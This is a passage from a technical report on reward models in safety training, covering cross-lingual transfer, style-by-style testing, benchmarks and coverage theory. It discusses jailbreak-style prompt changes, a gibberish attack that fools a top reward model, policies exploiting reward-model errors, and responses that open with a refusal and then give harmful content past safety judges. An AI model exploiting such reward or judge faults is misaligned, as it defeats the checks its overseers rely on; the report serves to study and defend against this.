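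Sometimes a reward model in a different language from the policy even worked better than one in the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is because it is harder for the policy to exploit. If a Spanish reward model overrates certain Spanish words, a Spanish policy can learn to use them, but it has little opportunity to use the English words that an English reward model overrates. Wu and colleagues found some support for this explanation, as individual words predicted reward scores slightly better when the reward model and the text were in the same language (an R² of 0.65, compared with 0.63). None of the tasks involved harmful requests.

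Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, collected 86,000 English preference pairs, some of them from the safety datasets PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuard, and translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained two 3-billion-parameter reward models on each language version and tested them on a translated RewardBench. On the safety section, the English-trained model beat the one trained in the test language in all eight comparisons, by between 0.2 and 4.5 points. In Korean, for example, the English-trained Llama model scored 84.3% and the Korean-trained one 80.9%.

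This is strong evidence that a safety preference learned in English can transfer to these four languages. It is weaker evidence that English is a better language to train in, because the English pairs were the originals and the others were machine translations. Good transfer on safety doesn't guarantee good transfer elsewhere. On ordinary chat in Chinese, the English-trained Llama model scored 54.7%, 14 points below the Chinese-trained one.

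*MM-EVAL* tested harder requests and some low-resource languages. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) translated harmful prompts and unsafe answers from WildGuard's test set, then had GPT-4o mini write a detailed refusal to each prompt in the same language. This gave 914 comparisons in ten languages. Of the five reward models and seven language-model judges they tested, only four chose the refusal more than half the time. The reward models chose it between 14.4% and 81.7% of the time.

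A model that scores 14.4% reliably prefers the unsafe answer, much as Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful-only reward models did. This fault exists regardless of language, so the effect of language has to be measured by comparing accuracy across languages. On average, accuracy was 18.4% lower in low-resource languages than in English.

The twelve models averaged 42% accuracy across all languages. A model that stopped understanding the text would move towards 50%, but lower accuracy in low-resource languages probably means these models moved further below it. They may still have recognised a full answer but no longer detected that it was harmful. This would be worse than the chance-level accuracy that Shen and colleagues found, because a reward model that scores harmful answers higher pushes the policy towards them. The comparisons should also have become easier in low-resource languages, since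 the refusals were more fluent than the machine-translated unsafe answers.

A separate test by Son and colleagues shows the loss of understanding more directly. They had judges score sensible reading-comprehension exercises and scrambled versions of them in 122 languages. In languages with less training text, the sensible exercises got lower scores and the scrambled ones got higher scores. One judge praised the Amharic version of a scrambled exercise but gave the English version the lowest mark.

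### Reward gaps in six languages

Zhao and colleagues measured how a model's preference for safe answers varies with language and compared it with how often attacks succeed. They used the 100 translated pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and defined the reward gap as

gap = (log-probability of safe answer / its length) − (log-probability of unsafe answer / its length)

Both probabilities come from the policy, so this gap differs from the one used elsewhere in this report, which is the difference between a reward model's scores. Each cell in the table gives the gap, followed by the attack success rate.

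| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 / 9% | 2.32 / 0% | 1.87 / 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 / 22% | 0.69 / 9% | 1.81 / 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 / 15% | 0.76 / 4% | 0.78 / 20% |
| Korean | 0.29 / 50% | 0.44 / 14% | 0.69 / 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04 / 55% | 0.42 / 24% | 0.14 / 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 / 57% | 0.41 / 26% | 0.20 / 98% |

Within each model, languages with larger gaps nearly always have lower attack success. In Gemma, this holds without exception. The gap is less useful for comparing models, since Llama has a gap of 0.29 and an attack success rate of 50% in Korean, while Gemma has a gap of 0.42 and a rate of 24% in Bengali.

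The gap and the attack success rate partly measure the same thing, because a policy that gives safe answers a higher probability will write more of them. The relationship between them therefore doesn't show that a faulty reward model causes unsafe behaviour. Dividing by length may also shrink the gap in languages whose words the model splits into many small pieces. Still, the gap is easy to measure and could help a developer decide which languages to test first.

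Zhao and colleagues also used the gap as a training target. Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), minimises

loss = (c × gap in the other language − original English gap)² + (change in the model's internal representation of English)²

where c is a scaling constant. DPO keeps trying to widen the gap on every pair, including badly translated ones. MPO instead aims for the gap that the model already has on the English version of the same pair, and the second term protects what the model learned in English.

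With the same 700 pairs, MPO reduced Llama's average attack success on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO reduced it to 14.7%. MPO's advantage was largest in Swahili, where attack success was 10.8% after MPO and 37.1% after DPO. Gemma started out safer and improved less, from 11.0% to 6.8%. On prompts that mix languages, MPO lowered Llama's attack success from 18.1% to 1.6%.

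The method can only copy a preference that the model has in English, so a prompt style that English safety training missed would remain a problem in every language. Scores for general conversation, knowledge and mathematics changed little or improved, but those tests would not detect a model that had started refusing harmless requests.

### The cost of caution in each language

Safety training can also make a model less helpful in some languages than in others. To measure this, Yoon and colleagues compared each of their four models with its altered version, which lacks the refusal direction. They gave both versions harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and GPT-5 mini judged which answer was more helpful. They call the altered version's win rate the safety cost. At 50%, neither version is more helpful overall.

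| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference | Difference with answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

According to the paper, users of other languages "consistently" bear a higher cost than English speakers. Its averages support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5 but not for Llama, and they show the reverse for Qwen3. The term "cost" is also slightly misleading. Gemma's 36.8% means that the judge usually preferred the original model, refusals included, even outside English, though the original's advantage was much smaller than in English.

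For Gemma and Qwen2.5, the difference does seem to be related to safety. On ordinary requests that shouldn't prompt caution, it shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Refusals account for only part of the difference, because often both versions answered but the original gave less usable or less complete information.

The researchers also ran a small training experiment, which is more informative about transfer. They trained two copies of Qwen3 8B on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. One copy also received 20,000 English safety examples, while the other received 20,000 more ordinary multilingual instructions. In English, the judge preferred the copy without safety data 57.9% of the time. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, it preferred that copy only 41.6% of the time on average. The loss of helpfulness from English safety data therefore appeared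 only in English. This could mean that the caution didn't transfer, which would leave the other languages less protected, but comparing helpfulness on harmless requests can't show that.

The safety of the four released models' answers to harmful requests varied only moderately between languages. Llama 3.3 had the widest range, giving unsafe answers to 7.9% of requests in English and 16.2% in Vietnamese. Qwen2.5 and Gemma were safer in Thai than in English. These differences are much smaller than those GPT-4 showed in 2024, but the study included no language with as little training text as Hausa or Igbo.

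### Languages in recent system cards

*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, still describes safety training as weakest in lower-resource languages. Recent tests of leading models concentrate on widely spoken languages. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a refusal test in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers 18 languages, but not Bengali, Swahili or Hausa.

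Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports combined results for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Without a system prompt, the model refused no harmless requests on sensitive subjects in any of the seven languages, and it responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests. On the Claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds its own instructions, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests.

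The harmless rate for all languages combined limits how low the rate can be in any one language. If each language had the same number of prompts and every failure were in one language, the harmless rate in that language would still be about 97% on Claude.ai, but it could be as low as 63% without a system prompt.

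## Testing a reward model style by style

The refusal rates in system cards describe a finished model. Before training any policy, a developer can look for faults by having the reward model score the same safe and harmful responses under prompts written in different styles.

### The paired test

The tester collects harmful requests, each with one safe response and one harmful response, and rewrites every request in each style of interest, leaving the responses unchanged. The reward model scores both responses under each version of the prompt, and the tester records the reward gap, which is the safe response's score minus the harmful one's. Accuracy for a style is the share of its requests with a positive gap. If the rewriting keeps the meaning, any change in the gap comes from the style. Gaps, unlike raw scores, can be fairly compared across styles.

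The tester should record the average gap as well as accuracy, because policy optimisation multiplies the odds of the safe response by exp(gap / β). If a new style shrinks the gap on a request from 4 to 0.5, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly, but with β = 1 the multiplier falls from 55 to 1.6.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, turn this kind of comparison into a statistical test. They convert each gap into the Bradley–Terry probability that judges prefer the better response, then subtract the probability for the changed input from the probability for the original. From the N differences they calculate

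t = mean / (standard deviation / √N) and effect size = mean / standard deviation

To check whether chance could explain the result, the tester flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a fall at least as large. The tester judges a reward model unsuitable for a type of input only if the fall is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the tester has chosen. The effect size partly measures how consistent the fall is, so a drop of one percentage point on every pair could produce a very large effect size. The tester therefore also needs the raw change in the gap.

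To catch a reward model that prefers every refusal, the tester adds harmless lookalikes, such as a question about how banks detect fraud, each with a helpful answer that should score higher than a refusal. The lookalikes need to be rewritten in the same styles as the harmful requests, or a reward model that favours refusal whenever a prompt contains slang would pass. Accuracy on the harmful requests and accuracy on the lookalikes should be reported separately. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless-only reward models average 52% across the two on XSTest, which looks like guessing but results from a strong and consistent preference for refusals.

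Keeping the responses fixed has a drawback, because a user who asks for a poem will usually get one. A second version of the test can replace the plain harmful response with a harmful poem. If the prompt requests a poem and the reward model ranks the plain response correctly but misranks the poem, the error comes from the form of the response.

### Averages and sample sizes

Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs in familiar styles, which make up 99% of the prompts, and on 50% in one unfamiliar style, which makes up the other 1%. Its overall accuracy is 0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 50% = 79.7%. Detecting this 0.3-point drop would take about 68,000 pairs and still wouldn't show which style caused it. In a training run with half a million prompts, about as many as Bai and colleagues used, the unfamiliar style would account for 5,000 prompts on which the reward model ranks safe and harmful responses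 no better than chance.

Each cell therefore needs its own estimate. For an accuracy of p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

At 75% accuracy, the margin of error is ±12 points with 50 pairs and ±6 with 200. Fifty pairs are enough to show that the reward model does better than chance on a style, but too few to distinguish 75% accuracy from 85%. The margin-of-error formula also fails near 100% accuracy. A reward model that ranks all 50 pairs correctly could still have a true error rate of about 6%.

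Using the same requests in every style makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a reward model ranks 170 of 200 pairs correctly in plain English and 150 in slang, with 24 pairs changing from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval of ±5 points. Two separate sets of 200 requests with the same accuracies would give ±8. But 20 rewrites each of ten requests are not 200 independent pairs, so a tester who pools styles should calculate the interval by resampling requests together with all their rewrites.

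Testing many cells produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, a reward model with no style-related faults would appear to fail by chance in about one of 20 styles, or 25 of 500 cells. Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the cells it flags. A developer can also retest the flagged cells with new requests. At 200 pairs each, 500 cells would need 100,000 prompts, so it makes sense to start with cells that have many policy training prompts and few judged pairs.

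### What existing benchmarks cover

Public benchmarks already contain comparisons with a known better response, but few vary the prompt's style. *RewardBench* (2024) includes 100 dangerous requests for which the reward model should prefer a refusal. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), RewardBench also has pairs in which the model should not refuse, so it can detect a reward model that favours refusals in general.

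Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, is weaker on this point. It has 450 safety prompts, and for each one the reward model must score a single refusal above three compliant responses. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A reward model that preferred every refusal would do very well, although the paper describes this as a test of both complying and refusing. The overall leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 96.7% on safety, but that doesn't show that it avoids over-refusal. Because most recent models refused these prompts, the researchers also used models with weak safety training, so a reward model might gain some accuracy by recognising weaker writing.

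*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a style test. It changes the comparisons in *RewardBench* in 28 ways that should leave the ranking the same. Some changes affect only the prompt, such as putting it into a simple cipher or adding text known to stop models from refusing. Others, such as paraphrases and typing errors, affect the prompt and both responses. The paper tested ten leading reward models, and all of them lost accuracy, often falling below chance. Among the seven that output a score directly, the model that was most accurate on the original comparisons lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

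They also trained their own reward model on general conversations, without explicit safety examples. The table shows its accuracy on the original comparisons and how many percentage points that accuracy fell after the changes.

| Section | Original accuracy | Fall after paraphrase | Fall after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.1 |
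| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 | 21.9 |

Paraphrasing lowered performance most on safety, where the other changes lowered it least. The reward model's safety preference may depend on particular wording, but the language model that wrote the paraphrases may also have softened some harmful responses. These figures also can't isolate the effect of prompt style, because the responses changed along with the prompts.

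Wu and colleagues also trained a version of this reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. Its safety accuracy fell by only 3.9 points after paraphrasing, but it started lower, at 78.9%. Across all the changes, it averaged 73.1% on safety, compared with 75.3% for the ordinary version. A worse reward model can therefore show a smaller drop, so testers should compare the models' accuracy in the new style.

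*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models detect what kind of answer a user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model wrote a prompt to suit each response, such as a request for a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so an item has 12 prompts in total.

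The best of 24 reward models picked the most suitable of the four responses 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Accurate models were not always stable. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and a much larger general language model, Qwen3-235B, both ranked about 70% of pairs correctly. The Skywork model put the four responses in the same order under all three phrasings of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B when it was asked to rank them in a list. This measure is strict, because even swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure.

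The benchmark's safety section contains only harmless English prompts that resemble harmful ones, and Zhou and Li filtered out responses with standard refusal phrases. On these prompts, the Skywork model ranked 73.2% of pairs correctly and kept the same order 56.6% of the time, which is useful evidence of instability under rewording. These results don't show how the model handles harmful requests, since a reward model could get every item right and still score a robbery plan above a refusal.

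### Faults behind a high score

A reward model with a good benchmark score can still be socially biased. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared the *RewardBench* scores of 24 models with their results on other tests. Models with higher scores tended to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones more often (rank correlation 0.67), and also more often preferred sentences that contradicted racial (0.56) and religious (0.52) stereotypes. For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance. The correlations for race and religion disappeared among reward models from the same family of language models, so they may reflect differences between families.

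Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had opposite biases in different categories, which its average concealed. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured the model's log-odds of preferring a sentence that contradicts a stereotype over one that repeats it, where zero means no preference. The overall figure was −0.04, close to neutral, but the figures by category were −0.56 for gender, −0.32 for profession, +0.29 for race and +0.42 for religion.

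Their checks on prompt wording resemble the paired test. In one set of moral comparisons, the reward model INF-ORM-70B preferred the acceptable action only 39.4% of the time when every prompt asked the same general question, but 99.6% of the time when the prompt gave explicit instructions. The instructions also made the task clearer, so the prompts differed in more than style. Still, a tester who used only the general question would have badly misjudged the model.

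A more extreme fault is giving high scores to text that has no meaning. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked the reward model that ranked first on *RewardBench 2*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the reward model's score, while a fixed scrambling of the language model's vocabulary turned its output into nonsense. The reward model gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and the nonsense an average of 43.8. All 800 nonsense responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random text averaged −3.4, so adding random text to a benchmark would not have revealed the fault.

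An ordinary policy is unlikely to reach these strings, because it starts from fluent text and is usually trained with a KL penalty for moving away from it. Zhang and colleagues used no such penalty. Their prompts were also ordinary, so the fault lies in the coverage of responses rather than prompts. This also limits the paired style test, which can find errors only on the responses the tester supplies, while optimisation searches for others.

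### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a safe policy

Benchmark accuracy predicts results well when the reward model only selects answers. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to every question in seven sets of tasks, and their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The tasks covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and none tested refusals.

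*CleanRM* (2026) compares methods of correcting for wrong labels in PKU-SafeRLHF when fitting a reward model. The researchers then trained policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Every correction method led to safer policies than ordinary reward modelling. On the FFT test, the safety score of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.287 with the ordinary reward model to about 0.52 with the paper's own method. Better reward models can therefore produce safer policies, although a policy that refused more often might also score higher.

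Among reasonably good reward models, however, benchmark scores predict little about how well the trained policy performs. In the PPO experiments in *RewardBench 2*, reward models that shared the policy's base model and scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark all produced policies that averaged 59.5 to 60.7 on nine tasks. A very low score was a useful warning, since training against the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. But the highest scorer, at 72.9, was built on a different base model and raised the average only to 54.5.

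*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among top models, higher scores on *RewardBench* correlated with worse results after RLHF. Similarly, Wu and colleagues' paraphrase-trained reward model was less accurate than the ordinary version on all four sections of the original benchmark, yet an AI judge preferred the outputs it led to in up to 59% of comparisons. The judge assessed general quality, so this is only indirect evidence about safety.

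Accuracy correlates weakly with the trained model's performance partly because it counts all wrong rankings equally. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), some errors do no damage in policy optimisation and some even help. Weighting errors by their expected harm usually gave a stronger correlation, but it could still be weak.

Results can also differ when the judge is the same. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B using Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench was 28.7% before training. When the reward was the probability that the response was harmless, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 4.0% and 15.3%. When they rounded the judge's output to pass or fail, the runs ended at 16.3% and 16.7%. Measuring the judge's accuracy before training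 could not have predicted these differences.

In the pass-or-fail runs, attacks on HarmBench succeeded less often than before. But Lee and colleagues also used a separate safety classifier to look for harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. As a share of all responses to harmful prompts, these rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points during training. A poor result in a style test is therefore a good reason to repair the reward model before using it, but doing well on the test is a much weaker reason to trust the policy trained with it.

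### Disagreement among reward models

The paired test needs responses whose correct ranking is already known. A developer can check whether several reward models disagree without such labels, and so can do it across all the policy training prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. The four toy reward models, for example, had the same gap on the training pair but gaps from 8 to −4 on the film script. A tester who compared all four could tell that the training data didn't determine the answer.

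Disagreement between reward models gives no warning when they share a fault. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed only the pronouns in a sentence, some leading reward models favoured male versions and others favoured female ones, so comparing the models would expose the problem. In their test of gender stereotypes, however, 12 of 16 dedicated reward models significantly preferred the stereotype and none significantly preferred the opposite, so most of them would have agreed on the wrong answer.

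Safety judges share errors too. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, confidently passed 15 of the same 30, compared with about three if the two judges' errors were independent. Lee and colleagues also had people label responses from late in training, and the final label was harmful for ten that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten, and two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught one. Some of these may be borderline, since the two annotators never agreed that a confidently passed response was harmful.

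Disagreement between the two reference judges did expose a likely fault when the researchers replaced Jev with WildGuard, another open classifier. One judge found no increase in harmful responses that WildGuard had confidently passed. The other found an increase in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful prompts. Most of the responses behind this increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for, like the apology followed by a robbery plan in the toy example. The first judge labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

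Each reward model has its own scale, so a tester looking for disagreement should compare which response each model prefers, or divide each model's score gaps between responses by their usual size on familiar prompts. Prompts on which the models disagree are good candidates for human judgement, and some developers also lower the reward on them during training. The tester should also have people judge a random sample of the prompts on which the models agree, because a fault that all the models share won't show up as disagreement.

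## What policy optimisation does where the reward model is wrong

A reward model's wrong rankings affect users only through a policy trained on them. The damage depends on the reward gap, the strength of the KL penalty and how the policy already behaves. We can calculate the effect for a simple case from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

### One policy, four prompt styles

Suppose a policy refuses a harmful request 70% of the time and gives a harmful answer the other 30%. Treat all its refusals as one response and all its harmful answers as another, so that the odds of refusal are 70/30, or 2.33. Policy optimisation multiplies these odds by exp(gap / β), so at the optimum

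compliance = 1 / ( 1 + 2.33 · exp(gap / β) )

The table shows what happens when the same request arrives in four styles.

| What the reward model does in this style | Reward gap | Compliance at β = 0.5 | Compliance at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly prefers refusal | +2 | 0.8% | About one in a billion |
| Has no preference | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Slightly prefers harm | −0.5 | 54% | 98% |
| Scores nothing, because the style is absent from policy optimisation | None used | Depends on generalisation | Depends on generalisation |

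The error in the third row is mild, since a reward model with a gap of −0.5 still predicts that judges will prefer the refusal 38% of the time. β determines whether it causes a moderate or an almost total failure. Complying every time instead of 30% of the time would gain the policy 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 points of reward. The KL penalty for that change is β × ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2β. At β = 0.5 the penalty is 0.6 points, which exceeds the gain, so the policy moves only partway towards full compliance. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.12 points, so the policy complies almost every time.

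Bai and colleagues used a β of 0.001. At that value, even a gap of −0.01 would raise the optimal policy's compliance to 99.99%. Their policies usually stayed within a KL divergence of 100 from the starting model, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. The limited length of training therefore probably restrained those policies more than the penalty did.

The exact solution gives the end point of training but not its speed. For a policy with two responses, training changes the log-odds at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the current compliance rate. This product is 0.21 at 30% compliance and 0.001 at 0.1%, so training starts about 210 times more slowly for a policy that almost never complies. Such a policy also has a safer optimum. With a gap of −0.5, compliance would rise from 0.1% to 0.3% at β = 0.5, and to 13% at β = 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning that makes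 compliance rare therefore gives some protection against a bad reward.

Average compliance can hide this failure. Suppose the style with the gap of −0.5 makes up 1% of harmful prompts and the other 99% have a gap of +2. Average compliance falls from 30% to 1.3% at β = 0.5 and to 1.0% at β = 0.1. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the weaker penalty was slightly safer, although it raises compliance in the rare style from 54% to 98%.

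If a prompt style is absent from policy optimisation, the reward model's scores for that style have no effect. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on other styles will probably change its behaviour on the absent style. Compliance might fall to about 0.8% if refusal carries over fully, stay at 30% if nothing carries over, or rise if the style resembles one in which training rewarded harmful responses. The KL penalty does not directly limit these changes, because training measures it only on the prompts in the run.

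### Coverage coefficients

Theorists summarise how far a policy has moved from its data with a coverage coefficient. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, define it for two policies as

C = average of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

where the prompts x come from a fixed distribution and the responses y come from π. Here π₀ is the starting policy, which also supplied the responses that people compared. C is 1 if the policy has not changed. If compliance rises from 30% to 98%, C is 3.2 for that prompt. If a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in two, C is about 250,000.

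The coefficient connects the reward model's error before and after optimisation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products,

average error on π's responses ≤ √( C × mean squared error on π₀'s responses )

With a mean squared error of 0.01, the average error on the new policy's responses is at most 0.18 points when C is 3.2. When C is 250,000, the limit is 50 points, which is too loose to be useful if typical reward gaps are around 2.

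Huang, Li and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for the KL-penalised objective. A policy that scores nearly as well as the best one also covers the best one's responses, so collecting data from good policies helps to find better ones. Without the penalty, two policies can earn almost equal rewards while each always gives a different response, so neither covers the other. However, the guarantee depends on a constant that grows roughly as exp(2R/β), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 1, the constant is about 58 at β = 0.5 and 485 million at β = 0.1.

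The coefficient is also an average over prompts, so a low value is weak evidence about rare prompt styles. At β = 0.1, the 99% of prompts with a gap of +2 each have a coefficient of about 1.43. Adding the 1% with a gap of −0.5 raises the average only to 1.45.

### Why a low average error is not enough

In a summary of a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri and colleagues ask when a small error in the reward model guarantees a good policy. They define a policy's regret as the difference between its true reward and the best policy's, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies' true rewards. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that data leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L. Error–regret mismatch is their term for low error combined with high regret.

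Any distribution that gives every prompt–response pair some probability is safe if ε is small enough. For single responses, the paper's sufficient condition is at best

ε < 0.7 × (probability of the rarest prompt–response pair) × L

The average error allowed across the whole dataset therefore depends on the probability of the rarest pair. If that probability is one in a billion and L is 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00000000007 of the reward's range. The proof shows that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible, so a better analysis wouldn't relax it much. Language models can write far more than a billion responses, so the required accuracy is unachievable for them.

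If the permitted error ε is fixed in advance, there may be no safe dataset. Suppose ε is 1%, and a policy could misbehave in 100 ways that share no responses and each lead to regret of at least L. At least one of these must make up no more than 1% of the data, so a reward model could overrate it without exceeding the permitted error. Fluri and colleagues give the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space, which the data would almost never contain. A policy could learn to write that way if the reward model scored such answers highly.

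Fluri and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, even with a KL penalty, is unsafe by their definition whenever every prompt has at least one bad response that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. This is true for any distribution of preference prompts, so adding prompt styles can't by itself guarantee safety in this sense if all the compared responses still come from the starting policy.

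A rare harmful response is dangerous because policy optimisation can make it common by exploiting an error that barely changes the reward model's mean squared error. If the starting policy gives a harmful answer with a small probability q and otherwise refuses, optimisation makes the answer as likely as refusal when the reward model scores it β · ln(1/q) points above refusal. For q of one in a million and β = 0.1, that is 1.4 points. If the refusal should have scored 2 points higher, the reward model has to be wrong by 3.4 points. An error that large on one response in a million adds only about 0.00001 to the mean squared error. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, the required error would rise by only 0.7 points, and its contribution to the mean squared error would fall by a factor of nearly 700.

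These are worst-case results, because one badly behaved reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues accept that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The definition is also lenient in one respect, because regret is an average over prompts. A policy that behaves perfectly on 99% of prompts and as badly as possible on the rest could have a regret of only about 1%, so even a "safe" distribution might permit a complete failure in one prompt style.

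Collecting unlimited data of the same kind may not help either. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly, so some errors are unavoidable. Training minimises those errors on the starting policy's responses. Once the policy changes, a different reward model would fit its responses better, so optimising against the fixed one may never reach the best policy. Liu and colleagues count the growth of errors during optimisation among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

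### Fixed pairs and fresh responses

PPO scores fresh responses from the policy throughout training, while DPO learns only from a fixed set of pairs. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO therefore needs better response coverage. They distinguish two conditions:

- Global coverage limits the ratio π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) for every response and every policy that training could produce.
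- Local coverage requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of π₀.

If global coverage holds, a DPO policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times the product of the limit on the ratio and the root mean squared error of its implicit reward. DPO has no guarantee without global coverage, even if the implicit reward is accurate on the starting policy's responses.

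Their proof uses three responses. For example, suppose the starting policy refuses half the time, gives a plain harmful answer half the time, and never gives a coded harmful answer. The best policy would refuse 90% of the time and give the plain answer 10% of the time. Now suppose DPO produces a policy whose implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both the refusal and the plain answer. At β = 0.1, each gets only exp(−1), or 37%, of the probability it should have. Refusal falls to 33% and the plain answer to 4%, leaving 63% for the coded answer. The DPO loss is no higher than the best policy's, because it depends only on the refusal's advantage over the plain answer, and the refusal is still nine times as likely.

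In this example the KL divergence is infinite because the coded answer started with zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be very large. With PPO, the KL penalty would apply if the policy began to write coded answers. Song and colleagues show that if no learned reward exceeds R′ in size, the final KL divergence is at most 2R′/β, and local coverage is then enough. Developers can enforce this bound on the reward by clipping or normalising it. Without the bound, PPO would fail on the same example, since the reward model could give the coded answer an unlimited score.

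The bound on the divergence can be loose. For R′ = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 20, which would let an answer that starts with a probability of two in a billion become certain. At β = 0.5 the bound is 4, and the answer would need to start at about 2%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limited KL divergence can still allow exponentially large changes in the probability of individual responses. PPO's advantage also depends on the reward model being accurate on average. If the reward model prefers harmful responses to prompts in a certain style, sampling fresh responses helps the policy find them.

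A hybrid method combines the two approaches by training on fixed pairs with DPO and calculating a KL penalty from fresh responses, which don't need preference labels. In a summarisation test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the hybrid's KL divergence was 27.1, compared with 44.9 for DPO alone. GPT-4 preferred the hybrid's summaries to the reference summaries 46.4% of the time, compared with 42.2% for DPO alone. These results support the theory's account of drift, but the experiments didn't include harmful requests.

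### When the prompts change as well

Both Huang, Li and colleagues and Song and colleagues draw all prompts from one distribution. Their coefficients measure response coverage and assume that prompt coverage is perfect. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) instead lets the preference prompts differ from those used to evaluate the policy. Dividing the probability of a prompt–response pair under the new policy by its probability in the preference data then gives a product of two ratios:

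[ share of prompt in evaluation / share in preference data ] × [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The same formula applies to policy training prompts. Suppose a style makes up 1% of these but only 0.01% of preference prompts, so the first ratio is 100. If harmful answers in this style rise from 30% to 98%, the second ratio is 3.3. Such answers are then about 330 times as common during policy optimisation as in the data that trained the reward model, and the overall coverage coefficient rises from 1.4 to 4.6. The coefficient exceeds 300 if the style makes up only 0.0001% of preference prompts, and is infinite if the style is missing, however well the preference data covers responses in the other styles.

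An infinite coefficient means that the theory gives no guarantee, but failure doesn't necessarily follow. The calculation treats each style as unrelated to the rest, whereas real reward models generalise. Hong and colleagues' English-trained reward models, for example, ranked safety pairs well in Spanish and Korean. A developer can't work out from coverage alone which missing styles will cause trouble, and has to test each style to find out.

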